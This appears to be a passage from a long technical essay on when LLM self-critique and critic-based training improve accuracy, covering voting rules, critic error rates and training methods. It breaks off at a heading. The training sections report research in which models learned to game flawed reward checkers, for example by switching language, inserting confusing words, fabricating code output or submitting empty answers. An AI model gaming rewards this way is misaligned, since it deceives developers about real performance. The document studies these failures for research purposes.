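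By the theorem, a majority vote over enough critiques can pass any threshold, but only if the critic is right more than half the time on both wrong and right answers, so d must be above 50% and f below 50%. This is because a majority vote exaggerates whatever most critiques already do. A critic that flags 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones is better than guessing, yet a majority vote over five critiques flags only 32% of the wrong answers, and a vote over a very large number flags almost none. GPT-4's graph-colouring critic had the opposite problem. It already rejected nearly every correct colouring, and a majority vote would have rejected even more.

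### How many votes should it take?

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, revision is as likely to break a right answer as to repair a wrong one (b = r = 50%), and the critic has a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. There are nine right answers for every wrong one, so self-correction helps only if d/f exceeds 9. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers under different voting rules if the critiques are independent.

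| Flags needed to revise | Wrong answers revised (of 100) | Right answers revised (of 900) | d/f | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 70 | 270 | 2.3 | −100 |
| 3 of 5 | 84 | 147 | 5.1 | −32 |
| 5 of 9 | 90 | 89 | 9.1 | +1 |
| 3 of 3 | 34 | 24 | 12.7 | +5 |
| 4 of 5 | 53 | 28 | 17.2 | +13 |
| 6 of 9 | 73 | 23 | 28.8 | +25 |

A majority vote of five critiques is not accurate enough for self-correction to help, and a majority vote of nine barely is. Requiring three critiques to all flag an answer works better than either, although it misses two thirds of the errors. It also needs only about 1.5 critiques per answer on average, because the developer can stop as soon as one critique doesn't flag the answer.

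Requiring agreement works better than a simple majority here because most answers are right to begin with. Before any critique, the odds that an answer is wrong are 1 to 9. Each flag multiplies those odds by 7/3 and each pass divides them by 7/3, so only the difference between the number of flags and passes matters. An answer is 21% likely to be wrong when flags outnumber passes by one, 38% when they do so by two, and 59% by three. With b = r, revising helps only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be wrong, so flags must outnumber passes by at least three, however many critiques the developer collects.

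Under a simple majority rule, a lead of one vote is enough to trigger revision. With nine critiques, the 5–4 votes send 17 wrong answers and 66 right ones to revision, which cancels nearly all the benefit of the clearer votes. Requiring six flags leaves those answers unrevised.

For a critic with accuracy a on both kinds of answer, the flags must lead by more than:

log([p/(1 − p)] · (b/r)) / log[a/(1 − a)]

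If the model is right half the time and b equals r, this is zero, and a simple majority is the best rule. At a base accuracy of 99%, the same 70% critic needs a lead of six. *Are qualified majority rules special?* (1984) derives the best majority for a committee from its size, its members' ability and the prior bias towards the status quo. In self-correction, the status quo is keeping the answer, and the bias towards it is [p/(1 − p)] · (b/r).

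### Critics of different quality

If the critics are different models, some will be more accurate than others, and equal votes give the best ones too little weight. Suppose one critic is 90% accurate and two are 70% accurate. A majority of the three is right 86.8% of the time, so the developer would do better to ignore the two weaker critics.

Nitzan and Paroush found the best weights in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). According to Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, the weights are optimal if the voters' errors are independent and the two possible truths are equally likely. Each vote then gets a weight of:

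log[a/(1 − a)]

A critic's weight is the natural log of its odds of being right, which is 2.20 for a 90% critic, 0.85 for a 70% critic and 0.41 for a 60% critic. The 90% critic outvotes two 70% critics but loses to three. A critic that guesses gets no weight, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because the opposite of its verdict is usually right. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* sets out when the best rule is a simple majority, a weighted or qualified majority, or the judgement of a single expert.

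Berend and Kontorovich also show that the pooled error shrinks roughly exponentially with the sum of (a − ½) · log[a/(1 − a)] over all the critics, where a is each critic's accuracy. A 90% accurate critic adds 0.88 to this sum, a 70% accurate critic adds 0.17, and a 60% accurate critic adds 0.04. One better critic can therefore reduce the error as much as many extra calls to a weak one.

Real critics usually have different accuracies on right and wrong answers, as a doctor may be good at spotting illness but poor at recognising healthy patients. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich study committees of this kind, allowing for the prior probabilities and the costs of the two possible errors. For self-correction, the calculation is simplest in terms of odds:

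odds that the answer is wrong = [(1 − p)/p] × (d/f for each flag) × [(1 − d)/(1 − f) for each pass]

Revising helps when these odds exceed b/r. The critic in the 100-answer example has a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 15%, so a flag multiplies the odds by 4 and a pass multiplies them by 0.47. At a base accuracy of 80%, the odds start at 0.25. If one critique flags an answer and a second passes it, the odds become 0.25 × 4 × 0.47 = 0.47. That is above the b/r of 0.375 for this fairly harmless revision, so the developer should still revise.

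### Estimating the critics' error rates

All these rules require knowing the critics' error rates. Berend and Kontorovich note that when the developer has to estimate them from test questions, no single rule is best for every possible set of true accuracies. Using the estimates in the log formula works well with enough questions, but after only a few, a critic may have a perfect record by chance, and the formula then gives it infinite weight. For small samples, they analyse a weight of a − ½ instead, which avoids infinite weights but underuses a single very good critic.

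The rates can be estimated even without knowing any of the right answers. Dawid and Skene introduced a method for this in 1979, for patients whom several clinicians had classified, and Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) explain it in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*. Applied to critics, the method starts with a guess about which answers are wrong, such as the majority verdict on each. It then estimates each critic's detection and false-alarm rates as if that guess were true. It uses these rates to recalculate how likely each answer is to be wrong, giving more weight to the critics that now look more accurate. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates settle.

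The result can depend heavily on the starting guess. The developer also can't tell from the verdicts alone whether the critics are good or get everything backwards, and must assume that they are right more often than not. Because the method grades critics by how well they agree with one another, three language-model critics that make the same mistakes will look reliable and outvote a better one.

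Karger and colleagues worked out how many judgments each item needs when workers of unknown quality label a large batch. They measure the crowd's quality, q, as the average of (2a − 1)², where a is a worker's accuracy. This gives 0.16 if everyone is 70% accurate and 0.04 if everyone is 60% accurate. The number of judgments needed per item to reach a target error ε grows in proportion to (1/q) · log(1/ε). Critics that are 60% accurate therefore need about four times as many calls as critics that are 70% accurate to reach the same reliability.

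With simple majority voting, the requirement can grow as 1/q² instead of 1/q when workers differ in accuracy. For example, if one worker in ten is always right and the rest guess, q is 0.1, and the guesses obscure the few reliable votes. But if a developer asks the same model several times, every vote has the same accuracy, so weighting the votes unequally gains nothing.

Weighting also needs enough data. In a test with 28 people and 50 colour-comparison questions, Karger and colleagues' method began to beat a majority vote only at about eight judgments per question. They assumed that workers come and go anonymously, so a good one can't be found and rehired. But a developer who identifies the best language model critic can keep using it.

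How accurate the pooled critic must be depends on the model's base accuracy. With b = r and a simple majority vote, the pooled critic must be wrong less often than the model for self-correction to help. If the critiques are independent and each is 70% accurate, nine are enough when the model is 90% accurate, but it takes 31 when the model is 99% accurate.

### When the critiques share their mistakes

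The calculations so far assume that a mistake in one critique doesn't change the chance of the same mistake in the next. Generating the critiques separately doesn't guarantee this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, voters who never influence one another can still make the same errors because they have seen the same misleading evidence or learned to think in the same way. Separate calls to one model also share the question, the answer under review and everything the model learned in training.

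A classic way to represent this is to have each voter copy an "opinion leader" with some probability. In a simpler version, suppose that half the time all three critiques in the earlier example repeat a single verdict, and the rest of the time they are independent. The unanimous rule now flags 52% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones. Its d/f falls from 12.7 to 3.2, far below the required 9.

The unanimous rule stops helping once the three critiques copy one another on about 5% of answers. The rule depends on false alarms almost never coinciding. Independent critiques would all wrongly flag a right answer only 2.7% of the time, so even rare copying raises that rate substantially. Requiring six flags out of nine can tolerate copying on about 20% of answers. With copying on 50% of answers, a simple majority can't reach the threshold with any number of calls, because its d/f never exceeds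 5.7.

How much several critiques help depends on which mistakes they share. Suppose each of three critiques misses 30% of errors and wrongly flags 30% of right answers. If they all miss the same errors but their false alarms are independent, a unanimous vote flags 70% of wrong answers and only 2.7% of right ones, for a d/f of 26. If they share every false alarm but detect errors independently, d/f falls to 1.1. Shared false alarms can therefore make the vote harmful, while shared misses limit how many errors the system can fix. A developer with an accurate model should first check whether repeated critiques flag the same right answers.

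More realistically, each answer has its own chance of being flagged. Some wrong answers are flagged by nearly every critique, and others are missed by most. Voting averages out the random part of the critic's error but not the systematic part, so as the number of votes grows, the majority's detection rate approaches the share of wrong answers that more than half of all critiques would flag. Its false-alarm rate approaches the share of right answers that more than half would flag.

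### What repeated judging did in practice

Iyengar measured this with eight language-model judges and answers from Llama-3.1-70B. Each call went to a randomly chosen judge, and a majority vote of up to nine calls decided whether to accept an answer.

On MATH-500, the judges shared many of their mistakes. Of the 11,015 wrong answers, a third were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, compared with the roughly 15% expected if their errors had been independent. Going from one call to nine lowered the false-alarm rate from 6.9% to 4.5%, while nine independent calls would have lowered it to less than 0.02%. The detection rate fell from 49.3% to 46.6%.

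Whether this counts as an improvement depends on how the system uses the verdicts. Iyengar's system generated several answers and submitted one that the judges accepted. More votes make the accepted answers less accurate if they increase the acceptance of wrong answers proportionally more than the acceptance of right ones. Here, acceptance rose by 5.2% for wrong answers and 2.6% for right ones. Nine calls lowered the best achievable accuracy on 61% of the problems, and the overall success rate hardly changed.

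The same votes would have helped with revision. The judges' ratio of detection rate to false-alarm rate, d/f, rose from about 7.1 to 10.4, because the false-alarm rate fell by a third and the detection rate by only a twentieth. With b = r, this raises the break-even base accuracy from 88% to 91%. The gain is modest for nine times as many critiques, but a developer who tested the judges only on choosing among answers would have missed it.

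On the science questions in GPQA, voting also helped with choosing answers. With nine calls, the judges accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more right ones. Success rose by 1.2 percentage points when the model wrote four answers per question, and by 4.8 points when it wrote 64. A forecast based on the judges' average error rates was about twice as high as these gains, because it didn't account for how the judges' accuracy varies with the difficulty of the question.

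The extra calls also leave less of the budget for other uses. When a judge call used as much of the budget as a new answer, asking for nine verdicts on every answer was never the best choice on either benchmark. On MATH-500, one verdict per answer was nearly optimal. On GPQA, always asking for one verdict scored 2.6 points below the best allocation, and always asking for nine scored 3.8 points below it.

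### Would a different model catch more?

Iyengar's judges were eight different models, and they still agreed on many wrong answers. Nine critiques from a single model would probably share even more errors. At a temperature of zero, the model gives nearly the same critique every time, so the extra votes add almost no information.

When a model reviews its own work, whatever misled it when it answered can also mislead it in every critique. Stechly and colleagues found GPT-4 worse at judging its own Game of 24 expressions than at judging the test set as a whole, but that doesn't show a bias towards its own work, since many of the other expressions were random and so easy to reject. To test for such a bias, researchers would have to show the critic the same mistakes twice, once as its own and once as someone else's. If the critic does better in the second case, presenting the answer as another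 author's work might be an easy way to raise detection. If the mistakes are simply harder for the model to see, the developer needs a critic with different weaknesses.

Switching to another model helps less if both models find the same problems hard. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between Llama-3-8B's and Gemma-7B's success rates on individual MATH problems. On 38 of the 128 problems, both models succeeded less than 5% of the time. Splitting the attempts between them added only 1.6 points, compared with the five it would have added if their failures had been independent. Even a large group of systems can fail on the same problems. Of the 500 software issues in SWE-Bench Verified, 26 were fixed by none of the 175 submitted systems, and 67 were each fixed by fewer than 5% of them.

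These figures describe models that answer questions, and a model may be able to criticise an answer it couldn't have written. But a critic that can't solve a problem often has little to check an answer against. The evidence on fixing errors is more encouraging, because the Llama models that Jiang and colleagues tested mostly got stuck on different questions. Using different models may therefore help more with fixing errors than with finding them.

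### Combining many weak critics

Under the theory of weighted votes, combining many different critics should work better than asking one critic repeatedly. Weaver, a 2025 system by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, merges the verdicts of many weak verifiers into one score for each answer. Its data include outputs from the eight judges above and from 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers numerically.

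Iyengar compared ways of choosing among Llama-3.1-70B's answers. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86% to 93% of the time, depending on the number of answers, compared with about 81% for the answer chosen by the judges' votes. On GPQA, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% using a single judge call.

The result on GPQA is possible even if the combined score is fairly accurate overall. Choosing the top answer out of many depends only on the highest scores, and if the verifiers share a few confident mistakes, those wrong answers will score highest. A system that revises only the lowest-scoring answers depends instead on how accurate the low scores are. Results on the two benchmarks show that a good record on one kind of question doesn't guarantee a good choice on another, but they don't show how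 many right answers would have received the lowest scores.

### Why two critiques were enough for planning

The clearest gain from pooling a model's own critiques comes from planning experiments by Bohnet and colleagues. On the smaller Blocksworld problems, a vote over five critiques by Gemini 1.5 Pro raised accuracy from 85.5% to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it reached with a validator as the critic. On Mystery Blocksworld, the vote raised accuracy from 35.2% to 37.8%, a difference small enough to be chance. Self-critique there was already close to the 37.3% reached with the validator.

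They also tested different numbers of votes on 1,000 problems of up to seven blocks, with eight worked examples in the critique prompt.

| Critiques per plan | First plan | Final plan | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.2% | 79.7% | 6.3 |
| 2 | 56.1% | 84.5% | 12.2 |
| 5 | 57.1% | 84.6% | 14.0 |

Two critiques worked as well as five because Bohnet and colleagues counted a tie as "wrong", so either of the two critiques could reject a plan. This rule, the opposite of requiring unanimous rejection, suits a critic that rarely rejects correct plans but misses many faulty ones. If such a critic catches 75% of wrong plans and flags 1% of correct ones, letting either of two independent critiques reject a plan raises detection to 94% and false alarms to only 2%.

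The same rule would do serious harm with the 70% critic and the 90% accurate model in the first example. Two critiques would flag 91% of the wrong answers but also 51% of the right ones, and d/f would fall from 2.3 to 1.8. The planning model started at 56% accuracy, so it had many more errors to fix and fewer right answers to lose.

The number of calls fits this explanation. Each attempt uses one call for the plan and one for each critique, so the model wrote about 4.1 plans per problem under the two-vote rule and 2.3 under the five-vote rule. The two-vote rule rejected more plans but used slightly fewer calls overall, because each plan needed fewer critiques.

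On a separate set of 1,000 problems of the same size, the model reached 92.7% with the validator as the critic. Five critiques therefore closed just over a third of the gap between one self-critique and a perfect critic, compared with nearly two thirds on the smaller problems. The longer plans probably contain more mistakes that most of the critiques miss, and a majority vote can't catch those.

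## How accurate must critiques be when they are used to train the model?

So far, each critique has affected only the answer it was about. Critiques can also be used to train the model. The critic judges thousands of answers, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind the critic approves. The trained model then answers new questions without the critic.

A critic that makes answers worse when used for revision can still be good enough for training. If its mistakes are random, it only has to be better than guessing, no matter how often the model is already right. If its mistakes follow a pattern that the model can learn, even a fairly accurate critic may not be good enough.

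### Learning from labels that are sometimes wrong

The basic theory is older than language models. In *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1988), Angluin and Laird asked whether a learner can find the right rule when some of its examples are mislabelled. Here, the rule would be for telling right answers from wrong ones, and the examples would be answers that a critic has labelled.

Suppose each label is wrong with probability η, at random. A rule that misjudges a share e of the answers disagrees with the label when exactly one of the two is wrong. That happens on a share e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η of the answers, which simplifies to:

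η + (1 − 2η)·e

As long as η is below one half, the rule with the fewest true errors is also the one that disagrees least with the labels. With enough labels, the learner can find it without knowing which labels were wrong. At one half, every rule disagrees with half the labels, so the learner can learn nothing from them.

Learning from noisy labels takes more data. When a fraction η of the labels are wrong, the noise shrinks the measured difference between a good rule and a slightly worse one by a factor of 1 − 2η. A difference half as large takes about four times as many examples to detect, so the number of labels needed grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². That is 1.6 times as many labels when 10% are wrong, 25 times as many at 40%, and 100 times as many at 45%.

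Most critics make one kind of mistake more than the other. In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues showed that learning is still possible if the two error rates add up to less than one. If a critic rejects a share f of right answers and a share d of wrong ones, its error rates are f and 1 − d. The condition is then f + (1 − d) < 1, which means d > f, or a Youden index (J = d − f) above zero. When both error rates equal η, J is 1 − 2η.

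If an answer has a probability x of being right, the critic approves it with probability:

(1 − d) + J·x

When J is positive, answers that are more likely to be right get more approvals. But if the critic misses most errors, a learner that follows the majority of labels will accept wrong answers, just as a majority vote over critiques does. Natarajan and colleagues deal with this by adjusting the learner's calculations for the two error rates.

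### The same condition in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning avoids that problem because it compares answers with one another. In a common version, the model answers the same question several times, and the critic gives a reward of 1 to each answer it approves and 0 to the rest. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when the critic makes random mistakes. A right answer earns an average reward of 1 − f, and a wrong one earns 1 − d. The difference is d − f, which is J. The training method also divides by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards. If w is the share of the model's answers to a question that are wrong, and k is the learning rate, then:

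rate of change of w = −k · (J/σ) · [w(1 − w)]²

Because the squared term can't be negative, wrong answers become rarer if J is positive and more common if J is negative. If J is zero, the model drifts at random. The squared term also makes learning slow when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Even a perfect critic can't help if the model never gets a question right, because there is no right answer to reward.

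Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They used unit tests as the critic and randomly reversed some of the verdicts. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

| Wrong answers rewarded (1 − d) | Right answers refused a reward (f) | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
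| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Accuracy rose whenever J was positive, barely changed when J was zero, and collapsed when J was slightly negative. The paper's title refers to a stronger claim, that noise changes only how fast the model learns and not where it ends up. The experiment doesn't settle that claim, because the runs stopped after 1,410 training steps, when the noisy ones were still behind.

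Training with a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps by the paper's estimate, but four times as much data according to the theory of noisy labels. The paper's estimate is lower because the equation describes the average change and omits random variation in which answers the critic misjudges.

Of the two runs with a J of 0.3, the one whose critic missed errors did worse than the one whose critic raised false alarms, the reverse of what happens when an accurate model revises its answers. The equation suggests why. When a model is right only 12.8% of the time, a critic that never rewards a wrong answer gives very few rewards, so σ is small and each reward has a large effect. Learning should then be about 2.3 times as fast as with the critic that rewards 70% of wrong answers. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the same calculation gives the opposite result, with learning nearly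 four times as fast under the critic that rewards 70% of wrong answers. So for accurate models, false alarms may do more harm than missed errors in training too.

Other experiments show that a positive J is not always enough. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty critics in this kind of training. In one, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on the maths benchmark MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, which still leaves a J of 0.4. In another study, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

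Gains can also appear when J is zero. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen many of the test questions. Comparing a critic with random rewards can therefore help show whether the critic's feedback contributes to the gain.

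### Why revising one answer takes a better critic

Each revision depends on a single verdict. If that verdict flags a correct answer as wrong and the revision makes it wrong, verdicts on other answers can't undo the error. In training, a mistaken verdict only shifts the model slightly in the wrong direction, and most of the other verdicts shift it back.

Base accuracy also matters less for training than for revision. A false alarm in training withholds a reward from a right answer but doesn't replace it with a wrong one. Training still moves the model toward right answers if right answers to a question earn more reward on average than wrong answers to the same question.

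GPT-4 lost accuracy when Laban and colleagues challenged its answers, although it changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. Counting each change as a flag gives a J of about 0.2. That is far too low for revision to help, but it would be enough for training if the critic's mistakes were random, though the developer would need about 25 times as many labels as with a perfect critic.

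Training with a critic can also raise accuracy more than using the same critic to choose among answers. Suppose each round of training makes the model give exactly the mix of answers that the critic approved in the round before. Each round then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by (1 − f)/(1 − d). For the critic in the 100-answer example, this is 0.85/0.40, or about 2.1. If the model starts at 80% accuracy on every question, it reaches 89.5% after one round, 94.8% after two and 97.5% after three. Drawing new answers until the critic accepts one stops at 89.5%, because it applies the critic's judgement only once.

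### When average error rates hide a problem

All of this assumes that the critic's mistakes are random. Unit tests make systematic mistakes, because a test suite with a gap accepts the same wrong program every time the model writes it.

Chuyifei Zhang (2026) measured how much this matters in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparisons before collecting the data. It used MBPP, the set of short Python problems mentioned earlier. In half the runs, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B earned a reward for passing the original tests, about three per problem. In the other half, it earned a reward for passing a separate set of about 105 tests per problem. Everything else was the same.

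After 400 training steps, the models trained with the larger test sets were 0.2 percentage points better on new problems. The upper limit of the estimate was 0.75 points, half the 1.5 points that Zhang had decided in advance would count as a real loss. This fits the theory, since the original tests still reject far more wrong programs than right ones, and J is positive on average.

The average did not show that the mistakes were concentrated on certain problems. Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 programs for each problem and noted which problems had programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. On those problems, 45.9% of the programs that later earned a reward failed the larger set, compared with 2.1% on the rest. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, all the reward went to programs that failed the larger set.

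Some of those programs were correct, and the errors were in the larger test set. Zhang checked all 2,821 cases and found that about 48% were definitely wrong.

Because this kind of training compares answers to the same question, J has to be positive for each question separately. If the tests for one problem always accept the wrong program the model writes most often, that program gets the same reward as a correct one, so training doesn't favour the correct one. Strict tests on other problems raise the average J but don't help with this one.

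The effect of these gaps on the finished model is unclear. On new problems with leaky tests, the models trained on the original tests did 1.6 points worse, but in a different model family they did 1.4 points better. The share of rewards that went to faulty programs didn't grow during training, even when two other models trained for twice as long. Untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, so training seems to have left existing errors in place more than it taught new ones. The models were small and the runs short, so this may not hold for larger models.

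### Mistakes that the model can learn to exploit

Training goes much worse when a model can use the same trick on every problem. The gaps in Zhang's test suites were specific to individual problems, so the model couldn't do this.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers. They started with a perfect checker and then introduced specific mistakes into its judgments. Random mistakes slowed training but made little difference to final accuracy, as the theory predicts.

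Systematic false alarms also mostly caused delay, because the models learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected every right answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive words that confused the language-detection software.

Checkers that systematically missed certain errors did lasting damage. When the checker accepted any answer close to the true value, it soon accepted almost everything, and accuracy stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the model learned to write Python code and then make up the output.

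Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference between the two words to how compatible the rewarded habit is with correct answers. A model can begin with "Certainly" and still do the sum correctly, but a model that writes code it can't run does so instead of calculating. How often the model already uses a phrase also matters, because training can only reinforce something the model sometimes does.

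The initial error rates didn't predict these results. One checker accepted wrong answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low, while another accepted wrong answers in only one of those directions. The second checker made strictly fewer mistakes, but training with it went worse, probably because it taught the model to err in that direction.

A critic's J can start out good and become bad over several rounds. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 50% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 10% of the time, and gives other wrong answers 40% of the time. The critic always approves that one wrong answer, always rejects the other wrong answers, and rejects 15% of right answers at random. Its detection rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 15%, so J is 0.65. If the model reproduces the mix of approved answers after each round, accuracy changes as follows.

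| Rounds of training | Right answers | The wrong answer the critic approves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 69% | 31% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 16% | 84% |

The first round removes every error the critic can detect. Its detection rate on the remaining errors is zero and J is −0.15, so each further round makes the model worse. A developer who measured the critic only at the start would expect steady improvement.

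More labels from the same critic wouldn't help because they would repeat its mistakes, just as a majority vote over repeated critiques can't correct a mistake they share. The critic's approval rate would also keep rising during the later rounds, so the training records would suggest that training was going well.

Gupta and Joshi describe similar failures with real critics. One language-model judge tended to approve answers that began with phrases typical of careful reasoning, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the model had learned to submit empty answers.

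A critic's detection rate can also fall because the model improves. In one study from the survey, a critic without access to the right answers detected 68% of a weak model's errors but only 17% of a stronger model's.

The risk is greatest when the model supplies its own reward. One such method treats the model's most common answer to a question as correct and rewards answers that match it. At the start of one experiment, only 37% of these majority answers were right, yet 92% of the rewards were correct, because even when the majority answer was wrong, most other wrong answers didn't match it and so weren't rewarded. This accuracy falls as training makes the model more consistent, because more of its wrong answers match the majority. In another experiment, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

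A better critic can help without checking every step, if its checks are frequent enough. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect checker on every tenth step, the models that had levelled off improved nearly as much as with perfect checking on every step. Preventing the collapse caused by "python" required a perfect check on every second step.

### Training on revised answers

A developer can also train the model to copy its own revised answers. The best-known early example is *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They gave a model prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. The model then criticised each reply according to a written principle and rewrote it, usually several times. They trained the model on the rewritten replies so that it would give such replies straight away.

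A model trained to copy revised answers learns from the ones that revision broke as well as the ones it fixed. If revision lowers the accuracy of the answers, the model learns to copy worse answers than its original ones. The critic therefore has to meet the threshold for one round of revision, rather than the low threshold for verdicts, unless the developer filters the revised answers.

That threshold was probably easy to meet here. The first replies came from a model trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, so many needed correcting. Rewriting a harmless reply also seldom makes it harmful. Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revised replies were still generally less harmful than the originals. For larger models, asking for a revision without a critique worked about as well.

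The second stage did use verdicts. The model judged which of two replies better followed a principle, and these choices trained a separate model that supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Too much training on this reward led the model to lecture users or add stock phrases of reassurance, which suggests that it had learned to exaggerate traits that the judge tended to choose.

### Training the model to correct itself

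A model can also be trained directly on self-correction to raise its correction rate or lower its corruption rate. It still revises one answer at a time, so it still has to meet the threshold for revision.

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used a method called SCoRe to train a model to correct its own answers. The training signal came from software that checked the model's answers against the answer key. The finished model had no access to these checks.

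They first tried ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, with repaired and spoiled answers given as shares of all answers.

| Training examples | First answer | Second answer | Repaired | Spoiled | Break-even base accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% | 24% |
| The model's own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% | 25% |
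| The same, plus right answers left right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 58% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% | 62% |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% | none |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 86% |

The model trained only on successful corrections kept changing right answers to wrong ones, because it had never seen a right answer that it should leave alone. Adding examples of right answers reduced this problem, but in one case the model stopped changing its answers at all. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse". The model can do well on the training examples by giving its best answer first and then repeating it.

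The other problem was that the examples contained the original model's mistakes. During fine-tuning, the model got better at correcting those mistakes and worse at correcting its own new ones. An accurate critic can't prevent this, because every training example was already labelled correctly.

SCoRe has the model practise on answers it has just written. In the first stage, training rewards good second answers while keeping the first answers close to those of the original model, so the model can't succeed just by improving its first attempt. In the second stage, training rewards good answers on both attempts, with a bonus if the second improves on the first.

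Before training, self-correction lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points, and after training it raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 came from correcting more wrong answers.

In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang and colleagues found a simpler way to teach both skills. They used ordinary training questions, which come with right answers, to make examples in which the model sees either a right answer and learns to keep it or a wrong answer and learns to correct it. They compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B.

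| Benchmark | Training | Accuracy before and after revision | Correction rate | Corruption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Ordinary | 39.3% → 40.3% | 17.7% | 24.8% |
| GSM8K | Both kinds of example | 36.0% → 44.2% | 18.4% | 10.1% |
| MMLU | Ordinary | 48.6% → 48.9% | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| MMLU | Both kinds of example | 51.2% → 55.5% | 24.0% | 14.5% |
| BoolQ | Ordinary | 63.6% → 63.8% | 42.8% | 24.2% |
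| BoolQ | Both kinds of example | 62.4% → 74.0% | 57.8% | 16.3% |

Here too, most of the gain on the first two benchmarks came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. On MMLU, the model even corrected a smaller share of its errors. The yes/no questions in BoolQ give the clearest evidence of better judgement, because the model corrected more wrong answers and also changed fewer right ones.

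Training on only one kind of example taught the model to respond the same way whether an answer was right or wrong. After seeing only wrong answers, it reversed nearly every answer on BoolQ, and its accuracy fell from 58.8% to 41.5%. After seeing only right answers, it changed almost nothing. The labels were correct in both cases, but the model could fit them without judging each answer.

More recent methods train the model to detect mistakes while it is still solving a problem. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) first trains a model to prefer correct steps in maths solutions. It then gives the model a solution with a wrong step and trains it to prefer flagging and fixing that step over carrying on. The training signal comes from 8,416 pairs of good and bad continuations. In a second version, GPT-4o adds an explanation of each mistake.

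The second version raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points on MATH and 0.9 on GSM8K across seven models. Part of that gain came from the first stage, which involves no correction. Llama-3.1-8B reached 51.8% on MATH with the first stage alone and 51.7% with the complete method.

Llama models trained with two earlier methods flagged 50% and 55% of their wrong steps, compared with 33% and 36% for the two versions of the new method. But the earlier methods lowered the model's MATH score from 50.4% before training to 48.5% and 48.7%. Too many false alarms could explain the drop, although these figures don't include how many right steps each model flagged.

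Proofs are harder to use for training because they have no final answer to compare with a key, so the reward has to come from a critic that reads the whole argument. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that both writes and checks proofs. The developers first trained a language model as the verifier, then used its judgements to reward the model that writes the proofs. They also rewarded that model for finding and fixing problems in its own proof before submitting it.

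To limit false alarms, the developers added a check on whether the problems that the verifier reported were real. Otherwise, a verifier could correctly reject a bad proof for a made-up reason, and a writer that followed the criticism would fix the wrong thing. As the writer improved, its proofs became harder to check, so the developers spent more computation on checking each one and trained the verifier on the results. This helps keep the verifier's accuracy from falling behind the writer's, but the writer would still be rewarded for a proof with a gap that all the checks missed.

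## How can one tell whether a system is above the threshold, and raise it if not?

A developer can test whether self-correction helps a system by scoring its answers to the same questions before and after revision, without measuring the critic separately. If revision corrects more answers than it spoils, by a margin larger than chance would explain, the system is above the threshold on questions of that kind.

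### Testing whether a gain is real

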